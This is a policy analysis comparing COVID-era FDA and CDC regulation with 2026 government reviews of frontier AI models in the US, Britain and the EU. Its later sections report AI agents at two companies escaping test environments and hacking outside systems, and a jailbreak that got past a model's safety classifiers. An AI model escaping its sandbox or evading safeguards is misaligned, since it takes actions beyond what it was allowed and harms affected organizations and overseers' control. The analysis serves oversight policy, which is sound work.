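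The CDC then lost more than a quarter of its staff. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*, the CDC's workforce was 26.7% smaller in February 2026 than in September 2024, and the FDA's was 21.6% smaller. CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* reports a union-backed count in which 3,539 of the CDC's 12,705 employees in March 2025 had left by May 2026, and another 271 were on paid leave and barred from working. The union has an interest in a high figure, but its 30% is close to the Partnership's estimate.

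The cuts reached senior staff too. The Partnership for Public Service found that the CDC had a Senate-confirmed director for less than one month between January 2025 and early August 2026. The number of career senior executives at the agency fell by 42.9% between December 2024 and February 2026, while the number of political appointees rose to six times its historical average. These changes affect independence as well as staffing, because an official whom the White House appointed and can remove will find it harder to refuse a request like the one for plasma.

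Rehiring has been slow. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reports a union analysis that found the CDC's new hires from January to July 2026 equalled 16.5% of the staff it had lost to layoffs, compared with 39% at the FDA. The union also counted about 50 CDC programmes fully funded by Congress but with few people to run them, so money alone has not restored capacity. Heckman's *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* (2026) reports that CDC leaders said in October 2026 they had nearly finished a hiring plan, but employees had been hearing similar things since March.

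The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, and its nominee for commissioner was awaiting confirmation (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). RAPS's *Tarver* describes the device centre, which reviews tests, as recruiting hard after its own layoffs.

Robert Califf, who ran the FDA under Presidents Obama and Biden and criticizes the cuts, writes in *Federal Service* (2026) that staff are still mostly meeting their review deadlines. He describes losses in expert advice to companies, inspections and the monitoring of products already on sale, which are the functions that an emergency strains most. In 2020 inexperienced developers needed a great deal of advice, and the FDA found most of the bad antibody tests after they had gone on sale. Review times can therefore stay normal while the agency loses capacity it would need in an emergency.

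### Six predictions for AI

Officials have also drawn lessons from the pandemic. On the 2024 panel, Laura Holliday of GAO said that agencies had known about faults in health data systems before 2020 and that the same faults now threaten AI tools in medicine. Hilary Marston, then the FDA's chief medical officer, said that expertise "is not just in government". This advice is sensible, but no event could prove it wrong, so each prediction below about government bodies that examine frontier models comes with an observation that would count against it.

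1. A sole evaluator becomes a single point of failure. If one body does all the examining, a bad method, a lost budget or a change of leadership there will halt reviews or leave the same flaw undetected in every model. The parallel with the CDC is imperfect, because the CDC was the only supplier of a test, while the FDA was the only American evaluator in good cases and bad ones alike. It fits best where an AI evaluator builds its own tests and so becomes a supplier too. A second evaluator helps only if it uses different methods. The prediction fails if a sole evaluator goes through a serious disruption and keeps finding flaws on schedule.

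2. Rules that officials drop under pressure let poor products through. If a government replaces review with notification and sets no deadline for a later check, models with flaws that a review would have caught will reach the public within weeks. The antibody tests are the main evidence. Most applications that waited for review had flaws as well, so the claim is about what reaches users and not about the quality of developers. It fails if models released under a waiver turn out no worse than reviewed ones.

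3. Applications exceed staff many times over. The FDA received an average of about 150 test applications a month and in October 2021 was deciding about 100. At those rates a regulator that starts with no queue has 600 applications waiting after a year, and a new applicant waits six months. Authorized products also create work. By October 8, 2021 the FDA had authorized about 400 tests and sample collection devices and more than 600 revisions to them, and AI companies revise their products more often than test makers do. A regime that covers only a handful of companies may escape this for a while. The prediction fails if waiting times stay steady as an evaluator takes on more models and more kinds of risk.

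4. Unpublished standards invite political decisions. Where nobody outside the agency knows what a model has to show, approvals and delays will tend to follow a company's standing with the government, or change after a senior official intervenes. The FDA gave way, or appeared to, on plasma, where it had only the legal minimum to point to, and held firm on vaccines. Clear evidence can do the same job as a clear standard, as when the agency refused to reinstate hydroxychloroquine. The prediction fails if an evaluator with no published criteria repeatedly holds up companies that the government favours.

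5. Regulators learn of faults from outsiders. An evaluator that hears mainly from developers will first learn of most serious faults from journalists, independent researchers or users. The FDA found out from press reports that few laboratories were testing, and a research team working without approval discovered that the virus was spreading in Seattle. The Johnson & Johnson clots came to light through an official reporting system, so a regulator can avoid this problem if it builds such a system before release. The prediction fails if evaluators without one still find most serious faults themselves, or hear of them first from the developer.

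6. Prepared rules and relationships shorten delays. An evaluator that already has agreements with developers, access to their models and a tested procedure will start work sooner than one that has to negotiate them for each release. South Korea got private laboratories testing much faster for COVID-19 than for Zika, largely because the two tests were alike and officials could reuse the procedure. Preparation should therefore help most with models that resemble earlier ones and least with a new kind of danger, just as South Korea's test law did nothing for its vaccines. The prediction fails if evaluators with standing agreements take as long to begin as those without.

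## American reviews of frontier AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using a new frontier model, which led its developer to withdraw it worldwide. The government also asked another company to delay the general release of its new model. Officials were still designing the review process that President Trump had ordered at the start of that month. These two cases and the condition of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, are the best American evidence so far on the six predictions.

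### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, about two months after the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The order appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and its third section sets out how the government will review new models:

1. Agencies build and maintain a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's cyber capabilities.
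2. They decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, makes this decision after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
3. Developers who choose to take part can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered.
4. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners".
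5. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to set this up. Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The FDA took 18 to 23 days to review each COVID-19 vaccine, but its reviewers started with finished trial data, whereas AI evaluators have to run many of the tests themselves.

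The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that its developer could not reliably control, would be covered only if it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift from AI safety to AI security. It also notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing budgets. Developers might decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find some risks. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems would also give hackers an attractive target.

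Companies may have less choice about participating than it appears. The newsletter article *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that incentives effectively compel them to take part. The benchmark is classified, so a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, and having a say in who gets early access is commercially valuable. The article also considers the possibility that companies will ignore the framework if nothing forces them to use it, though events in June made that less likely.

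### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework on time but has not published it. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed on August 3 that it was final but gave no details. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

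Most smaller companies and developers of open-source models did not get a preview of the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, because everyone else has to build models without knowing the rules.

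The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, Hale (2026) reported on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The framework was still not public on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A few days later the government released 132 pages of records with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

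The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that at the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before. Nobody has reported a release since then. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, lists what outsiders still do not know, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models before release.

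### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic turns both off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
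| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 has safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Before the release, American officials, the British institute and private groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat these safeguards. None found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

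The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

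The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood from officials that the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Amazon researchers had found it and written a report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

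The government attached conditions when it lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It will share new jailbreaks and safeguards with them and supply staff and computing power for government testing.

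### Was the suspension justified?

The government explained its decision only briefly, saying it feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anonymous sources also linked the decision to a group connected with China, but The Next Web treats that as unconfirmed.

Anthropic's own position still supports a reasonable case for the government. Anthropic had decided that Mythos's full abilities were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. A serious gap in them would have defeated the purpose of having two versions. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus put the argument more bluntly on X, saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables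 Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the software flaws it exposed were minor. In its tests, several weaker models already on sale, including one from OpenAI, could find the same flaws. It also warned that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent process for doing so.

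In the formula for the two kinds of error, the two sides disagreed about H, the harm that the flaw would do. If other models on sale can do the same thing, the suspension prevented almost no harm, and users lost access for 18 days. Officials may have worried less about this jailbreak than that the team that found it might soon find a wider one. That concern could justify a short pause for more tests, but it does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners.

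Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the result. It reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as a threat to national security. The department either acted before hearing from its testers or gave more weight to something they had not considered.

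Critics also suspected retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in March the department declared the company a "supply chain risk". Kahn reported that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If that is right, the government tried a milder measure before turning to export controls.

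The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that outsiders cannot check whether it was legitimate, because the government acted without explicit authority from Congress, public criteria or a duty to disclose its reasons.

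It also calls the suspension a stark contradiction of the order's clause on licensing. This overstates the legal conflict, because the clause limits only what section 3 of the order authorizes, and the Commerce Department used its separate export powers. The legal distinction hardly mattered in practice to Anthropic's customers. Lutnick announced on June 30 that the company no longer needed an export licence, and wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

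The agencies that paused Johnson & Johnson vaccinations for 11 days in 2021 named the side effect and published a count of cases when they let vaccination resume. In 2026 officials published nothing comparable to show why the model had become dangerous on June 12 or safe on June 30.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26. Instead it gave them to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government, and said the government had requested this (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The company added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems.

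Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a wider release after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. OpenAI set the general release for July 9, thirteen days after the preview. Officials worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services could use the models to find weaknesses in software.

OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but it did so two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's product. The Center for American Progress argues that every new frontier model now faces the threat of export controls. OpenAI's stated reason was that a short limited preview was the quickest way to a broad release while it helped officials develop a repeatable process. Both explanations could be true, since the fastest route to market depends on what the government might do if a company refuses.

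No one outside the government and OpenAI knows what the testing found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 13-day delay prevented any harm. The release roughly followed the sequence in the order, with trusted partners first and the public later, even though the agencies had not finished the framework. That makes GPT-5.6 a better guide than Fable 5 to how reviews may normally work.

### A small evaluator with no permanent head

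CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). At an assumed cost of $250,000 per employee, that would pay for at most 40 people. The FDA had 180 people working on coronavirus test applications in March 2021.

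In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISSI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, has been acting director since then. CAISSI also stopped publishing its reports on how AI models performed in safety tests, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

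The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but the White House has been taking more control of it. Two former officials told reporters that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

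Supporters of the move think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Operation Warp Speed had both, which gives this view some support. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry or the administration. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice while the centre publishes nothing.

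CAISSI's small budget also weakens its independence. Testing a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, and Anthropic has promised to provide some of it for government work. This could make the tests better and faster, but it also leaves the centre dependent on a company it is supposed to judge. Drug companies also pay for the trials that the FDA reviews, but the FDA has the staff to rerun the analysis of a vaccine trial. A centre of CAISSI's size may have to accept more on trust.

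In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Officials have not said how they will monitor compliance. The president has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. When reporters asked about CAISSI, the White House mentioned the force but did not answer their specific questions about the centre.

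### One official in two roles

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objects that the order gives the NSA's director too much authority. On its reading of section 3, the director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so nobody can tell whether the government has chosen partners fairly.

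The federation proposes a modest remedy in which federally funded research centres that already do classified work, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would independently assess the evaluations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and government agencies would still make the final decisions. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts.

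The pandemic record suggests that combining the two roles is not the main weakness. The FDA held both roles for COVID-19 vaccines, with good results, but it had published its standard in advance and outside experts questioned its staff in public. Neither constraint applies to the NSA's director, and neither applied to the FDA when it authorized plasma.

The government has good reasons to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold without making them less dangerous. Attackers could also learn which abilities worry American intelligence agencies most. Vaccine makers had no comparable way to cheat, because knowing that a vaccine must prevent half of cases does not make a bad vaccine more effective.

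This is a good reason to classify the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not to withhold the framework, which is unclassified and contains the procedure. Without revealing any tests, officials could publish who decides, how long they may take, what reasons they must give and how a company can appeal. These are the details that Anthropic and the Center for American Progress most wanted in June.

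The other argument for an informal system is flexibility. Models change every few months, so a formal rule could go out of date as quickly as the FDA's test templates did in 2020. An agency that negotiates each case can consider new evidence immediately. The Fable dispute ended in 18 days without a court case.

Londoño takes the opposite view in a Cato Institute article, arguing that a review system created by Congress would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Under the current system, Anthropic had to negotiate privately, and the public learned about the jailbreak from the press. His argument is persuasive on accountability but less so on speed, because a formal appeal could easily have taken longer than 18 days.

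### How the predictions have fared

| Prediction | Verdict in the United States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sole evaluator becomes a single point of failure | Untested | Several bodies tested Fable 5, and CAISSI's results are no longer public |
| Dropping review lets poor products through | Untested | The government added reviews in 2026 |
| Applications exceed staff | Untested | Few companies take part, and there are no figures on waiting times |
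| Unpublished standards invite political decisions | Partly borne out | Private negotiation settled the Fable case, but officials also delayed OpenAI |
| Regulators learn of faults from outsiders | Borne out in one case | Amazon researchers found the jailbreak |
| Preparation shortens delays | Untested | Both companies already had testing agreements |

The best-supported prediction is that officials will learn of serious faults from outsiders. American and British government testers had worked on Fable 5 for weeks before its release, but the government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers. Amazon works with Anthropic on security, so its researchers were not complete outsiders, and Anthropic denies that the fault was serious. However, Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves disclosed in 2026 that some of their AI agents had broken out of test environments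 and hacked other systems. If officials first heard of those incidents from the companies, the prediction failed in more serious cases than the one that supports it.

The evidence that these decisions were political is mixed. As predicted, nobody outside the government knew what standard a model had to meet, and the Fable dispute ended through talks between Anthropic and a cabinet secretary. Anthropic, which was already fighting the administration, was also treated more harshly than OpenAI. But that may be because Fable 5 was already on sale and had a known jailbreak, while OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and agreed to wait. Officials also delayed OpenAI, even though it had signed a contract with the Defense Department after Anthropic's talks with the department broke down. One such delay does not contradict the prediction, which allows for occasional exceptions, but repeated delays to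 companies in good standing would count heavily against it.

CAISSI lost two directors in a few months and stopped publishing, but it was not the only evaluator. The NSA has its own benchmark, and the British institute and private groups also tested Fable 5. CAISSI may also have kept testing models without publishing the results. The prediction was about missed flaws and halted reviews, and the public evidence shows neither.

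The voluntary pact of September 2026 is the closest American parallel to the notification policies of 2020, because companies check their own models and the government has announced no later review. It is looser in one respect, since the FDA required developers to tell it which tests they were selling. The pact did not replace a review requirement, so it cannot show what happens when a government drops one. If officials suspended the reviews under Executive Order 14409 to keep up with a competitor, a better test would be whether models released afterwards were worse than those released before.

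There are no public figures on how many models are waiting for review. The two reviews in the summer of 2026 took 13 and 18 days, but some of that time went to negotiations and new safeguards, so the durations are a poor measure of workload. The framework may never produce a queue like the FDA's if only a few large companies use it. Extending it to smaller developers, as the coalition's complaint about the preview might suggest, would make the system fairer but add work for a very small staff.

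Preparation is the hardest of the six to judge. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and officials had access to Fable 5 before its release, but this did not prevent an 18-day shutdown. The prediction was that prepared evaluators would start sooner, and they seem to have started early here. The delay came from a decision by other officials, which no testing agreement covered. OpenAI had a similar agreement and a shorter delay, so the agreements cannot explain the difference between the two companies. A fair test would need a developer with no such agreement, whose model the government wanted to examine at short notice.

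## The British and European AI evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times CAISI's budget but no legal power to examine a model. It is the most direct link between pandemic policy and AI oversight, because the government modelled it on the taskforce that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers, and in December 2026 it was considering using them against OpenAI and Anthropic.

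### The Vaccine Taskforce

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. The next month Matt Hancock, the health secretary, asked Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, to lead it. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the offer surprised her and that her conditions for accepting included a direct reporting line to the prime minister, rapid decisions, a dedicated budget and a six-month term.

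The taskforce bypassed some of the usual procedures. Hancock approached Bingham directly, and her team could negotiate with vaccine makers instead of inviting bids. But according to Bingham's witness statement, a committee of ministers made the big spending decisions, officials made the smaller ones, and the business secretary answered to Parliament for the money. Officials also checked her business interests before confirming her appointment.

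By the end of 2020 the taskforce had secured access to seven candidate vaccines, and Britain had authorized Pfizer's nine days before the United States did. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) reports that 85% of adults in England had received two doses by the end of October 2021, when planners had assumed 75%. Buying and delivering the vaccines had cost £5.6 billion by then. The taskforce deserves only part of the credit, since the health service gave the injections and a separate regulator, the MHRA, decided whether the vaccines were good enough.

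Bingham doubted that the government had learned from this. At the inquiry's hearing in January 2025, she criticized the civil service for moving people between jobs so often that few became experts, and for paying consultancies to do work that would have built its own staff's skills.

### What the government copied

In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. It was originally meant mainly to help Britain build and adopt advanced AI, according to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. By the time the investor Ian Hogarth became its chair, safety research was its leading task. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised it "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. The government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce,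 and in November 2023 Sunak announced that it would become a permanent institute.

| Feature | Vaccine Taskforce | AI taskforce and institute |
|---|---|---|
| Outside leader | Bingham, a biotech investor | Hogarth, a technology investor, at first |
| Link to the prime minister | Formal reporting line | Its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister |
| Money | Billions of pounds, mostly for buying and delivering vaccines | £100 million at the start, mostly for research |
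| Specialist staff | Industry experts | AI researchers, many from companies |
| Duration | Six-month term for its chair | Permanent |
| What companies stood to gain | Large advance orders | Free expert testing and some credibility |
| Separate regulator with power to refuse | Yes, the MHRA | None |

The government copied the features of the vaccine programme that help a public body move quickly, but not two others that mattered at least as much, purchasing power and a regulator that could block the product. A vaccine maker that refused to deal with Bingham could lose a large order, but an AI company loses little by refusing to deal with the institute. The MHRA could keep a bad vaccine off the market however much the taskforce had paid for it. If the institute finds a serious danger in a model, it can warn the company and ministers, but no British regulator has the job of stopping the release.

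The institute also differs from the Vaccine Taskforce in its independence from companies. The taskforce bought from companies but did not owe its existence to them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at which the heads of three companies whose models it tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, told Sunak how fast their technology was improving.

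Ministers still like the taskforce format. Vallance, now a lord, chairs a new AI Taskforce for the prime minister, which is meant to set the government's strategy on growth and public services and does not examine models.

### What the institute has done

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with attracting specialists even though companies pay more.

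It has also had early access to important models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was one of only a handful of organizations to have both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to its department's annual report, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. That figure is self-reported and does not show how many vulnerabilities the tests missed. Amazon researchers, for example, found the Fable 5 jailbreak.

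The AI Security Institute's published research gives outsiders more to judge. The institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

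That result affects how much a review can achieve. Suppose a government holds back a closed model for 30 days because it is good at hacking. If a comparable open model will appear in four to seven months anyway, the delay gives defenders between a seventh and a quarter more time to prepare. The extra month helps if defenders use it, but it does not stop the hacking ability from spreading.

The institute has also published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and it gives away Inspect, its testing software. Several other national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators in the United States. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The shared software makes it easier to start testing, but a flaw in it could affect many evaluators at once, as the flaw in the CDC's test kit affected many laboratories.

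### Seventeen days without early access

The institute has access only if companies agree to it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the opposition politician Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about it in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

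Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted time to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

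The Trump administration reversed its request after 17 days. Companies could again share models with Britain before release without getting into trouble with the US government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption probably lasted longer for Anthropic, since the Financial Times report came before the White House's request.

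The American position had some logic, since a model that can find thousands of software flaws is a security risk wherever it is stored, and each additional tester is another place it could leak from. But the British institute had handled Mythos and Fable before their release, and nobody has reported a leak from it. The request also removed a second group of testers when they could do the most good, because a flaw found after release has already reached users.

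Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help set standards for private testing firms, which an accreditation body could certify. They also suggest that it do more research on verification, meaning ways to check what AI developers and their systems are doing. These changes would make the institute useful even when companies deny it early access. They would not replace early access, though, because private firms also need a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

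### The missing law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urged Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, to keep that promise. Ritchie argues that the case for a law rested mostly on predictions in 2024 but now rests on events, such as Mythos finding thousands of previously unknown security flaws. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has asked ministers whether voluntary commitments are still enough.

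Parliament had not passed such a law by November 2026, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still relied on companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. Ministers could wait for an international agreement, which might bind American companies more effectively than British law alone but could take years. Without anyone else's consent, Britain could pass a narrow law requiring companies to submit their most capable models before selling them there. Companies might respond by releasing models later in Britain than elsewhere, and the White House might object again.

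Money is also changing the relationship between the government and the AI companies. In October the government allocated £415 million to four security programmes. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory may well need their help, but a government that relies on two companies for both access and resources will find it harder to publish something that embarrasses them. The Commons committee raised a related concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who took a lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of a public research agency.

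### The AI Office

European law gives officials powers that British testers lack. Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can now investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

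The Act sets out the order in which the AI Office would normally proceed:

1. It asks a company for documents and other information.
2. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company has to give them access.
3. It can tell the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales.

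The AI Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing these models, so it is closer to the FDA's power to act on tests already on the market.

When the Commission created the AI Office in 2024, it planned to hire about 140 people, including lawyers, economists and policy staff as well as technical specialists. The office also has work besides frontier models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism in Europe that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, publishes the newsletter.

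The office can also draw on the Act's Scientific Panel of independent specialists, who can formally alert it if they think a model poses a serious risk. The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A separate Advisory Forum represents companies and civil society. On November 16, the AI Office briefed the forum on enforcement and recent AI incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

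### The first investigations

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two companies left their test environments and broke into outside systems. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three other organizations. Both companies disclosed the incidents and voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

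Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

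On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organization based in the EU.

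### Does the Act cover a company's own tests?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market. Some lawyers say this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on either incident, because the agents escaped during tests.

The Commission could argue that the incidents count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with the plans raised with Bloomberg. The Act gives this argument some support because it requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to address risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The Commission could also argue that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, since the agents did reach real computers. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which does not describe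 an accident very well.

The most practical reply depends on whether a company was already selling the model in Europe when the agent escaped, which officials can establish. If so, the exemption would no longer cover the model. If the model was still unreleased, the lawyers have the stronger argument on the exemption, and the Commission would have to rely on the passage about development.

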